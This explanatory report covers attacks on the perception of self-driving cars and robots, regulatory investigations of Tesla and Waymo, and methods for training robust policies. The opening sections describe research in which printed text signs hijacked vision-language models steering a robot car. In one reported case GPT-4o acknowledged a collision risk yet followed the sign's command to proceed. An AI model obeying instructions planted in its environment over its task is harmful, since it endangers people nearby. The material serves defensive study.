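The physical test used a small robot car in a hallway with another robot car blocking its way, so the correct command was to stop. The signs were printed and placed either on the blocking car or beside it.

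| Model | No sign | Sign on the other vehicle | Sign beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

These figures measure how often the model told the car to proceed when given photographs from the car's camera, not how often the car hit anything. The photographs included real differences in light, position and print quality, so they are better evidence than images with digitally added signs. In one answer, GPT-4o noted that moving forward could cause a collision but still told the car to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe.

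The choice of words mattered more than the design of the sign. In the landing task with GPT-4o, signs with poorly chosen words in optimized colors succeeded 6.3% of the time, while signs with well-chosen words in plain colors succeeded 25.5% of the time. Optimizing both words and colors raised the success rate to 72.8%. A computed pattern without words was much less effective in a landing test on another model, LLaVA. It succeeded 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the image and 40% of the time when it covered 64%.

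According to Burbano and colleagues, GPT-4o was more vulnerable on new images because it recognizes text better. A more capable model could therefore be easier to attack this way, unless its training also teaches it which instructions to ignore. The researchers tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, which both date from 2024, so the exact success rates may not apply to current models.

Burbano and colleagues did not test any production car. The driver-assistance company Mobileye told Ismail that such an attack would matter only if a single vision-language-action model handled all of a car's sensing and control. Its own system combines several models with separate safety checks. An unnamed source at a self-driving company also said that no production car relied solely on a vision-language model. Both comments come from the industry, but they are consistent with the checking layer that Waymo describes.

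Independent checks should work better against some commands than others. If a sign directs a car into a crosswalk, radar or lidar can still detect the pedestrians. If the sign sends the car the wrong way down an empty one-way street, those sensors may detect nothing wrong, and the car has to rely on its map or on other signs. Mobileye said that its system also gives less weight to a new sign if other vehicles have not followed it. But other vehicles would not yet have followed a genuine sign at a new construction site either. Burbano and colleagues similarly note that a car that ignored all text could not follow legitimate instructions from road workers.

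### Patterns that confuse depth cameras

Many drones and robots estimate distance with two cameras side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two images, while a distant one hardly shifts. Software finds the same point in both images and calculates its distance:

Z = f · B / d

Z is the distance to the object, B is the distance between the cameras, d is the shift between the two images in pixels, and f is the focal length, also in pixels. With cameras 30 centimeters apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a shift of 30 pixels means the object is 10 meters away.

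Repeated patterns make it hard to tell which points match between two camera views. If an object 10 meters away shifts by 30 pixels between the views and has identical stripes every 10 pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbor. It then measures a shift of 40 or 20 pixels and places the object at 7.5 or 15 meters. This error comes from the geometry of the two views, so it can affect both traditional software and neural networks.

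The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that researchers led by Sara Rampazzi found this weakness in multiple sensors, algorithms and AI models. In a driving test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The announcement shows that the effect is possible on real equipment but gives no success rates to show how reliable it is.

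The design of a pattern matters a lot when it covers only a small area. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a small patch with a simple repeated pattern barely changed the estimated distance, which was 7.1 meters for an object 7 meters away. More carefully structured patterns did fool a commercial depth camera. An ordinary striped surface is therefore not always dangerous, especially if other parts of the object are easy to match.

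Distance and speed also limit what these experiments can show. In *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), a ground vehicle approached printed patches from 10 meters away and stopped at 2 meters, recording about 144 pairs of images per test. A car at 50 kilometers per hour covers those 8 meters in about 0.6 seconds. The vehicle had no lidar to measure the true distance, so the researchers compared the depth estimates with values calculated from the images.

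An older attack, *DoubleStar* (2021), aimed light at the stereo cameras of drones to create false depth. The attacker did not need to know the drone's software, but could not control the false distance precisely. Its developers warned that the attack might fail on machines that also use lidar, radar or sound to detect obstacles.

### Tape and scratches on the sensor

Other attacks alter the sensor itself. At USENIX's VehicleSec conference in August 2026, Marco Calipari and colleagues from Munich presented an attack that shifts the view of a camera or lidar. Laskov (2026) explains in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that the attacker has to stick a particular kind of tape over the sensor, but reports no success rates or driving results.

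If tape turned the apparent view by one degree, an object 50 meters away would appear almost 90 centimeters to one side, which could put a vehicle partly in the wrong lane. A car with several sensors might detect that one doesn't match the rest, but an attacker who could reach one sensor might be able to reach others too.

Scratches on a lens may also distort a camera's estimates of distance. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) treats such scratches as a form of attack. It notes that earlier work on tampering with cameras, for example with stickers, mostly relied on designed patterns and did not explicitly model physical imperfections. Grit and careless cleaning can also scratch a lens, so engineers have reason to study this fault even if they think sabotage is unlikely.

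### Are such attackers realistic?

Someone who wants to cause a crash can take down a stop sign or put an obstacle on the road without knowing anything about neural networks, and doing so endangers human drivers too. The sticker attacks on commercial cars failed in 28 of 30 tests, so they are an unreliable way to cause a crash. A source at a self-driving company made a similar argument to Ismail, saying that all driving depends on some trust in the surroundings and that an attack that fools some vehicles or people won't fool all of them.

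The main reply is that cars with the same software can share a weakness, so a design that fools one car may fool every other car of that model, whereas human drivers differ in what they notice. The commercial tests only partly support this, because the two successful attacks worked every time on one car but neither worked on any other.

The tested cars could have come from any of five brands, each of which sold between about 365,000 and 1.9 million vehicles in the United States in 2023. Models within a brand may use different sign readers, but a weakness in even one popular model could affect many cars.

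A physical attacker cannot reach all of those cars at once, even though they share software, because a sticker affects only the cars that pass it. The attacker has to put up a copy in each new place. A missing stop sign also affects every passing driver, but people are likely to notice and report it. Stickers that look like ordinary graffiti might stay up longer. The printed commands are easier to spot because people can read them, though Burbano and colleagues found that signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked. A manufacturer that learns of a weakness may be able to correct it in the whole fleet with a software update.

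The comparison with vandalism also leaves out attackers who need the machine to keep working but make a specific wrong decision. Someone trying to escape a police drone would gain more by making it follow another car than by crashing it, and a thief might want a delivery drone to land on a particular roof. Removing a road sign wouldn't achieve either goal. In the drone tests, the printed commands caused this kind of wrong decision.

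The attacks also require different kinds of access. Anyone can print a sign, but the printed-command attack works best for someone who can test it on the same model and knows the robot's instructions. The tape attack requires physical contact with the vehicle, and someone who can touch the sensor could also cover or break it. But such an obvious failure would probably make the car stop, while a slightly shifted view might let it keep driving with false information.

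The weakness in depth cameras is worth fixing even if there is no realistic attacker. Rampazzi pointed out that misleading patterns can occur naturally, for example on a striped fence. If a fence causes one car to brake suddenly, other cars with the same cameras and software may do the same whenever they pass it.

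## Crashes, investigations and rules for systems on the road

Crash investigations cover real glare, dust and floodwater, but they start from trips that went wrong. The most detailed public case on poor visibility involves Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and remains responsible.

### Tesla's system in glare, fog and dust

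On October 17, 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD because of four crashes in poor visibility. In one of them, a 2021 Model Y killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023, as Green Car Reports noted. In its first summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), NHTSA estimated that 2,410,002 vehicles had the system and described the possible defect broadly as a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. On November 5, it sent Tesla a first list of questions, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024).

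The agency closed that evaluation on March 18, 2026, and opened an engineering analysis the same day. Electrek (2026) describes this as the last step before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall. By then the agency had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the opening summary of the analysis, puts the number of Teslas equipped with FSD at 3,203,754, whether or not anything failed in them. It also lists six more recent incidents that might be related.

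NHTSA had also narrowed the alleged defect. It was now asking whether FSD detects when its cameras can't see well enough and warns the driver in time.

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by August 12. Tesla asked for more time on eight of them, including the requests for details of each crash and for Tesla's tests and design changes. *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for those eight to September 23. By early December 2026, there were no reports of a recall or of the agency closing the case.

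### What the detector missed

Tesla developed a degradation detector when it began to rely on cameras alone in 2021. The detector should recognize when glare, fog or dust makes the camera images unreliable and alert the driver early enough to take over. NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions the car can overcome itself, such as ordinary rain that the wipers clear or darkness that the headlights light up.

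In the closing summary of the first evaluation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

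A late alert is almost useless at highway speed. A car at 65 miles per hour covers about 29 meters per second. If the system needs two seconds to recognize fog and one more to issue an alert, and the driver takes another 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels about 130 meters before the driver brakes. Stopping on a dry road takes roughly 60 meters more. NHTSA asked Tesla how long FSD takes at each step between the moment something first obscures its view and the moment it hands over control.

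The detector's task is hard because it has to judge how well the cameras can see from their own images. An image in which dust hides a car looks much like an image of an empty road, so the network may be wrong without indicating any uncertainty.

Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the detector the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. NHTSA said in March 2026 that the available data raised concerns about both the original detector and the updated one. The agency did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

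Tesla has described a second remedy, which it calls direct photon counting. It is meant to give the network the sensor's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture, in which very bright areas can lose detail. In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla said this eliminated the loss of camera performance in glare. It could plausibly help against low sun, but fog and dust are a different problem because they scatter light before it reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked which cars have the feature and whether it would have helped in each crash.

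A more sensitive detector would catch more real problems but also raise more false alarms. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* reports that truck drivers have complained of automatic brakes reacting to the shadow of an overpass. NHTSA asked Tesla what it had changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards.

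The agency also asked why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. Drivers learn to ignore a warning that sounds too often, but a silent yellow message is easy to miss, especially for a driver who believes the car can cope. NHTSA listed 15 public statements by Tesla or its chief executive, Elon Musk, including "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and asked whether each one was accurate.

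### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

Tesla removed radar from its cars even though radar still works in fog and dust. Musk argued in 2021 and 2025 that using both radar and cameras makes a car less safe, because when they disagree it is unclear which is right. Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI team, said in a 2021 talk that the company's radar could not reliably distinguish a bridge from a stationary vehicle, so cars sometimes braked unnecessarily. Tesla has also argued that people drive with their eyes, and that each extra sensor adds cost and work.

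The usual reply to Musk's objection is that disagreement between sensors is useful information. Suppose that in strong glare the camera and the radar each miss 10% of stopped cars, independently of each other. If the car brakes when either sensor detects something, it misses only 1% of stopped cars, but it also brakes for false alarms from both sensors. If it brakes only when both agree, it misses 19%, which is worse than using the camera alone. Musk's objection therefore applies to a badly chosen rule for combining sensors, but it is much weaker against a system that relies more on the radar when the sun is low and more on the camera near a bridge. Tao and colleagues' network weighed its sensors in a similar way in simulation.

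Radar could also help the degradation detector, because a car has reason to slow down when its radar detects a vehicle that its cameras miss. A camera-only car has no comparable independent check.

Tesla engineers reportedly warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and Musk overruled them. Musk later conceded in private messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no satisfactory radar was available. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, attributes both points to Electrek's coverage and adds that such radars are now common.

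During the first evaluation, Tesla gave NHTSA a document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it particularly relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of cameras, and has asked for the emails, test records and reports behind it. The public file doesn't show what the document contains.

The nine crashes do not prove that radar would have prevented any of them. The radar Tesla removed was an older design with its own weaknesses. A fairer test would compare similar Teslas with and without radar in the same conditions. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any comparisons of system performance across configurations, and for its tests in poor visibility before and after the change.

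### Waymo cars in floodwater

Waymo's robotaxis carry cameras, lidar and radar, but these sensors did not keep one from driving into floodwater on April 20, 2026. The car approached a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the water swept the car, which had no passengers, into a creek in San Antonio.

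Waymo recalled all 3,791 vehicles that had the affected driving system. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company said the vehicles tended to slow but not stop for such water on faster roads. The sensors had a clear view and detected the danger, but the car responded incorrectly, so a better degradation detector would not have helped.

On the day of the incident, Waymo changed its maps and added weather-related restrictions to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood, but these changes did not teach the cars to stop for floodwater. A month later, another empty Waymo car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta and was stuck for about an hour, as O'Kane (2026) reported in *Waymo expands pause to four cities as robotaxis keep driving into floods*. The restrictions relied on National Weather Service alerts, and the Atlanta street flooded before any official warning,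 according to daily.dev's summary of that report. Waymo then suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. San Antonio had been without service since late April.

Keeping a car away from dangerous conditions can work well when people can predict them. This approach fails in a sudden storm, so the car also needs to recognize deep water and avoid driving into it. Waymo was still developing a final remedy in May 2026.

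Roadworks have caused similar problems. In a June 2026 recall over freeway construction zones, Waymo told NHTSA (2026) that its system had sometimes failed to recognize a zone or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In November, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after they repeatedly entered active construction zones, and the company stopped freeway driving nationwide. The same month, it issued two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. In the second case, a car followed an officer's directions, then briefly had its view of the officer blocked and was involved in a collision, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo says its cars still cause far fewer injuries than comparable human drivers. That can be true even if they handle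 floods and roadworks badly, because these conditions are a small share of their driving.

### Which rules cover which errors

These investigations and recalls include no confirmed malicious attack on a deployed vehicle's perception, and none attributes a crash to one. People have interfered with driverless cars in cruder ways, as in San Francisco in 2023, when activists immobilized robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their hoods. An attack on perception could still go unrecognized, because the attacker could remove a sticker or switch off a projector before investigators arrived, and the crash might then look like an ordinary perception error.

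The main engineering standards divide such errors by cause. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a camera that stops working. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation, such as when low sun prevents a working camera from detecting a truck. It also covers misuse that designers can foresee, such as a driver who stops paying attention. It excludes cyberattacks, which fall under ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021. Under that standard, engineers identify possible attacks, estimate their likelihood and harm, and reduce the risk throughout the vehicle's life. All three standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them.

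In countries that apply UN Regulation No. 155, a manufacturer must show that it has an organized process for finding, testing and monitoring cyber risks before it can get approval for a new type of vehicle. The European Union has required this for new types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States doesn't apply the regulation.

A sticker on a stop sign does not fit clearly under either ISO 21448 or the cybersecurity rules. If a child puts it there for fun and the car misreads the sign, the error looks like a performance limit under ISO 21448. If someone designs the same sticker to fool the car, it is an attack, but the cybersecurity rules mainly concern the vehicle's electronics, which the attacker never touches. The network receives the same image in both cases, so a manufacturer that assigns the two causes to separate teams could find that neither team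 handles the sticker.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems both to cope with errors and faults in the system or its surroundings and to resist attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err. The article doesn't apply directly to cars, because the Act leaves vehicles to the EU's existing approval laws. It only requires the European Commission to take Article 15 into account when it writes new technical rules for AI safety components under those laws. The start date for AI in regulated products, originally August 2027, therefore doesn't by itself create a new duty for carmakers.

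European regulators also intervene earlier than US regulators. A European authority must approve a vehicle type before it is sold. Eight EU countries had approved FSD by October 2026, and a vote on EU-wide approval had slipped to December at the earliest, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD changed its mind mid-intersection* (2026). US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, none of which sets a minimum for how well a system like FSD must see in fog. NHTSA relies mainly on investigating defects and seeking recalls, usually after crashes have occurred.

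One federal standard addresses part of the problem. It would require new light vehicles to brake automatically for vehicles and pedestrians from September 2029, with tests at various speeds and in various conditions. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying the requirement to 2031 for most manufacturers. Jacob (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*, reports that the agency found 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA finalizes the delay.

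### What crash reports leave out

Nobody outside Tesla can calculate the crash rate in bad visibility, because the number of miles driven in those conditions isn't public. Nine crashes would be alarming in 9 million such miles, and much less so in 900 million. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for mileage by visibility.

An average crash rate over all conditions doesn't show how safe a system is in any one of them. Tesla says that FSD was 4.1 times less likely to crash than manual driving over 100 million kilometers in Europe. In an invented example, an automated system has 1 crash per million miles in clear weather and 20 in fog, while human drivers have 4 and 10. If 1% of the miles are foggy, the system averages about 1.2 crashes per million miles and the human drivers about 4.1. The system would look more than three times as safe overall, even though it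 crashes twice as often in fog. The comparison is even less informative if drivers tend to switch the system off when fog appears.

The count of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Severe crashes may be especially easy to miss. The Office of Senator Markey points out in a letter that a crash can destroy the equipment that transmits the data, so Tesla's automatic reporting system receives nothing.

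Secrecy makes the remaining records hard to check. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents in the public file were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes the same problem with newer federal records, which list a Tesla driver-assistance system as engaged in three more fatal US crashes. That alone doesn't show that the system caused them.

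Even a full report may not separate the effect of visibility from other weaknesses. In September 2026, NHTSA began investigating openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance system, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). Those crashes have the kind of obstacle in common, not the weather. When a Tesla hits a stopped car in glare, investigators need to know whether it would have braked for the same car under a cloudy sky.

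When an attentive driver takes over in a dust cloud and prevents a crash, the detector's failure does not appear in crash records. Under NHTSA's July letter, a crash counts if FSD was active at any point in the last 15 seconds, even if the driver had already taken control. Records of drivers taking over, matched with the sun's position and local weather, would give investigators many more cases to study than crashes alone.

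## Training methods that aim to harden a policy

Crash investigations can show which conditions a driving system handles badly. One way to improve its behavior in those conditions is to train the policy with bad sensor readings and disturbances. Engineers can add these at random or search for the ones that do the most harm.

### Random variation

Domain randomization varies the looks and physics of a simulator during training. Before each trip, the software picks settings such as the color of the walls, the brightness of the lamps and the grip of the floor. The policy drives under those settings, and the training algorithm adjusts it to collect more reward. Over many trips, this amounts to maximizing an average:

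max over π of E[J(π, ξ)]

ξ (xi) stands for the settings, J(π, ξ) is the total reward that policy π collects under them, and E is the average over the random choices of ξ. In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019) describe the aim as varying the training enough that the real world looks like just another variation. CAD2RL, which Fereshteh Sadeghi and Sergey Levine published in 2016, was an early success. They trained a drone to avoid collisions in simulated hallways with random textures and lighting, and it then flew in real buildings without training on any real images.

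A policy can score well on average and still fail disastrously in rare situations. Suppose a fast policy crashes in one setting out of 1,000 and loses 100 points each time. The crashes lower its average by only 0.1 points per trip, so if its speed gains it 0.2 points on every trip, it scores better than a slower policy that never crashes. For this reason, Pan and colleagues argue that randomization protects only against common situations.

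Image augmentation randomly changes only the images. In RobustNav, it helped a robot cope with a narrowed field of view but made the robot worse at coping with a spattered lens.

Engineers can also put the noise inside the network. In a method called NoisyNet, some of the network's weights take the form

w = μ + σz

where z is a random number with an average of zero that changes during training, and the training algorithm adjusts both μ and σ. The method's developers wanted the policy to explore more varied behavior. The older way to explore is to take a completely random action from time to time.

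Two studies by the same researchers reached opposite conclusions about whether this noise also protects against attacks. *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) found that networks trained with random actions did better under attack in two Atari games. *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) found the opposite in three games, with almost the same perturbation budget. Part of the difference may be because the 2017 comparison used networks that had trained under attack. Some may also be due to chance, because the 2018 study trained only two networks of each kind per game. Both studies used the one-step gradient sign method, so neither shows how the networks would perform against a stronger, multi-step attack.

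The 2017 study also found that moderate attack during training can help. When the attacker altered 20% or 40% of the training frames, scores fell at first and then recovered. The resulting networks played almost as well as ordinary ones on clean screens, and better under attack. At 80% or 100%, the networks did not recover during the experiment.

### Training on the worst input

For an image classifier, the objective of adversarial training is

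min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no entry of δ exceeds ε in size

The inner step looks for the change δ to image x, within the budget ε, that most increases the loss L, measured against the correct answer y. The outer step adjusts the network's parameters θ to lower that loss on the altered image. In practice, the two steps alternate, one batch of images at a time.

Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty, because the policy has to collect its own training data. If an attacker disrupts it from the start, it may never find the rewards it needs to learn from. Fischer, Stalder and colleagues (2019), in *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by dividing the work between two networks:

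1. A student network plays the game, and the software stores what happens.
2. A second network learns the value Q(s,a) of each action from the stored, unaltered screens.
3. An attack alters a stored screen s to make the student less likely to choose its preferred action.
4. The student learns to choose the action that the second network rates highest on the unaltered screen, even though the student sees only the altered one.

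The main part of the student's loss is

L = −log p(a* | s + δ)

where a* is the second network's preferred action and p is the probability the student gives it. If p is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if p is 0.1, it is about 2.3. The attack never corrupts the second network's lessons, so the student always has a sensible example to copy.

The table shows average scores over 15 games. The student trained against a one-step attack, and the test used a stronger four-step attack with the same budget of 0.004, about one brightness level out of 255.

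| Game | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Hardened, no attack | Hardened, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.0 | 0.0 | 29.3 | 27.9 |
| Bank Heist | 222.0 | 3.3 | 112.7 | 121.3 |
| Pong | 20.2 | −20.7 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Boxing | 95.9 | −2.8 | 93.3 | 70.3 |
| Road Runner | 9,407 | 0 | 11,920 | 9,293 |

Training against the weaker attack therefore gave considerable protection against the stronger one. When there was no attack, this training halved the score in Bank Heist but raised it in Road Runner. Results in these two games are especially uncertain because Fischer and colleagues found that an agent often did well on one level and scored almost nothing on the next.

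The test used the same kind of change as the training, with the same maximum size. Protection against such changes doesn't necessarily extend to natural ones. In Korkmaz's Atari tests, a slightly brighter screen made an adversarially trained policy fail but hardly affected an ordinary one.

### Penalizing sudden changes of action

Zhang and colleagues, who proved the limit on how much reward false observations can take away, turned that limit into a training method. Their 2020 paper adds a penalty to the usual loss:

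L(θ) = L₀(θ) + κ · Σ max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

L₀ is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, the sum runs over the states s in a batch of training data, and κ (kappa) is the penalty's weight. As in the limit, D compares the policy's action probabilities in s with those in a false state ŝ from the attacker's set B(s).

For policies that output action probabilities, Zhang and colleagues measured D with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. For networks that estimate the value of each action, they instead used a penalty that applies unless the normally preferred action stays ahead of every other action by a set margin, whichever false state the attacker chooses. In both cases, the robot can collect experience from true observations, so the attack doesn't stop it from finding rewards.

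The example of the two junctions, which need opposite turns but which an attacker can make look alike, shows what can go wrong. Suppose the policy follows its observation with probability x, which is at least 1/2. Without an attack, it scores x on average. The distance D between its action probabilities at the two junctions is 2x − 1, using total variation distance. Training then looks for the x that maximizes

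x − κ(2x − 1)

If κ is below 0.5, the best choice is x = 1, and the attacker can make the policy fail every time. If κ is above 0.5, the best choice is x = 1/2, so the policy chooses at random with equal odds. No value of κ makes the policy both accurate and safe. The penalty is more useful when the correct action is the same for every image the attacker can produce, as is usually the case when the attacker changes a camera image only faintly.

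### A second agent that interferes with the robot

An opponent can also disturb the robot's movements. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Lerrel Pinto and colleagues trained a second agent to apply forces to a simulated robot. The objective is

max over π, min over ν, of E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ)]

where the robot's policy π chooses action aₜ, the opponent's policy ν (nu) chooses push bₜ, and γ is the discount on later rewards r. The two agents take turns learning. First the opponent stays fixed while the robot learns to collect more reward, then the robot stays fixed while the opponent learns to reduce that reward, and the cycle repeats. The robot therefore faces harder pushes as it improves. In simulated balancing and walking tasks, the resulting policies also coped better with changes in mass and friction, so some of the robustness carried over from pushes to different physics.

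Pan and colleagues objected that this opponent only tries to lower the average reward and doesn't specifically look for catastrophes. They built a version for a simulated racing car that uses camera images to choose among nine combinations of steering and speed. The car's policy first drives alone for 550,000 steps, because it earned no reward when the opponent started too early. The opponent then takes full control for one action after every ten of the policy's.

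The car earns a small reward for making progress along the road and receives −2.5 when it is damaged or stuck. To estimate risk, the network has ten separate output layers, which learn from different random samples of the car's experience. Each produces its own estimate of the value of an action. The policy then uses an adjusted value:

Q̂(s,a) = Q(s,a) − λ · Var[Q₁(s,a), …, Q₁₀(s,a)]

Var is the variance of the ten estimates, and λ (lambda) is 0.1. Suppose all ten estimates for staying behind a slower car are 1.0, while five of the estimates for overtaking are 3.0 and five are −0.6. Overtaking has the higher average, 1.2, but its variance is 3.24, so its adjusted value is 1.2 − 0.324 = 0.876. This is below the 1.0 for staying behind, so the policy stays behind. The opponent's value formula adds the variance instead, which steers it toward situations where the estimates disagree.

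The table shows the average catastrophe reward per trip, using each method's best results. Values closer to zero are better. Every method except the first uses ten output layers.

| Training | No disturbance | Random actions | Trained opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one output layer | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ordinary | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Random actions | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Opponent | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
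| Random actions, with risk term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Opponent, with risk term | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Training with random actions gave little protection against the opponent, even with the risk term, although training with the opponent also helped against random actions. One reason is that forcing a crash takes many deliberate steps in the same direction. Random actions rarely produce such a sequence, so a policy that trains only with them gets little practice at resisting a steady push toward the wall.

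These results come from one simulated oval track and don't show how each policy would cope with a new opponent trained specifically to beat it, which would be a harder test. Another weakness is that the risk term measures disagreement between the ten estimates rather than the danger itself. If all ten correctly predict a 1% chance of a serious crash, the variance is zero.

### Practicing with the faults of real robots

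Instead of searching for the worst disturbance, engineers can measure what goes wrong on real robots and reproduce it in training. Xu, Jin and Shimada (2026), in *NavRL++*, did this for a navigation policy that runs on both drones and four-legged robots. Separate software turns camera or lidar data into 144 distances to fixed obstacles and a list of up to five moving ones. The policy first learns in a clean simulation. It then trains further with five kinds of fault:

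- random errors in the distances, the moving obstacles' positions and speeds, and the robot's own state estimate;
- missed detections, with each moving obstacle disappearing from the list 30% of the time;
- delays of up to 0.1 seconds in the sensor data;
- delays of up to 0.04 seconds before a command takes effect;
- motor control that responds up to 40% more weakly or strongly than normal.

At the robot's usual top speed of 2 meters per second, the two delays together can create a 28-centimeter gap between its actual position and the one the policy uses. In tests on a policy without the extra training, missed detections lowered the success rate by more than 5 percentage points, the most of any single fault. Each of the other faults lowered it by about 1 to 3 points. All five together lowered it by more than 10 points, and by more than 15 in the most crowded scenes.

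Xu and colleagues compared two networks, one that uses only the latest readings and one that also uses those from the last two seconds. The table shows success rates with all the faults present, averaged over three levels of crowding.

| Network | Trained with faults | Fixed obstacles only | Fixed and moving obstacles | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest readings | No | 99.3% | 86.4% | 92.9% |
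| Latest readings | Yes | 68.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| Two seconds of history | No | 99.7% | 81.3% | 90.5% |
| Two seconds of history | Yes | 99.9% | 88.3% | 94.1% |

The extra training helped the network with history and badly damaged the one without it. History should help with missed detections, because an obstacle that vanishes from the latest list of detections still appears in earlier ones. But missed detections don't explain the damage, which occurred almost entirely in scenes with no moving obstacles to miss.

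The scenes with moving obstacles contain just as many fixed ones, so a policy that had only become worse at avoiding fixed obstacles should have done worse in both kinds of scene. Perhaps it often got stuck when nothing around it moved and ran out of time, which counts as a failure. Each figure in the comparison comes from 10,000 trips, so chance differences between trips can't explain the drop, though a second training run might still turn out differently.

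The test used the same five faults that the policy had trained with. A test in a different simulator, with different physics and sensor models, gives better evidence that the skills transfer. With moving obstacles, the full system succeeded on 94%, 85% and 81% of trips as crowding increased, compared with 68%, 65% and 50% for the researchers' earlier system. But the new system also had a better network and better basic training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training with faults.

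The physical robots avoided pedestrians, explored unknown spaces and inspected indoor surfaces, but Xu and colleagues reported no success rates for them. The policy could also make a robot hesitate or move back and forth in gaps with less than about 10 to 20 centimeters of clearance on each side.

### Learning from varied routes

A policy that learns only from an expert's routes may not know what to do after a wrong turn. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation*, tried to fix this in a system called ScaleVLN, which follows written directions through simulated buildings. After training by imitation, the policy tries each instruction eight times, choosing its moves partly at random. Each route k then gets a reward:

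rₖ = exp(−dₖ²/2c²) − 0.25 · max(Lₖ − L*, 0)/L*

Here dₖ is the final distance to the goal, c is the 3-meter limit for success, Lₖ is the length of the route, and L* is the length of the shortest route. The first term drops to zero if the robot stops beyond the limit. The algorithm compares each reward with the average for the same instruction:

Aₖ = rₖ − average(r₁, …, r₈)

The method makes the moves on routes with above-average rewards more likely and those on routes with below-average rewards less likely. Suppose there are four routes. One goes straight to the goal and earns 1, and another reaches it with a 40% detour and earns 0.9. A third fails without a detour and earns 0, and the last fails after traveling twice the shortest distance and earns −0.25. The average is about 0.41, so the policy learns to favor both successful routes. It can therefore learn from a route that starts badly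 and recovers.

The algorithm also gives more weight to moves that approach the goal along a good route. If all eight attempts at an instruction fail, the policy has no correct route of its own to learn from, so the software saves the instruction and later trains the policy on the expert's route.

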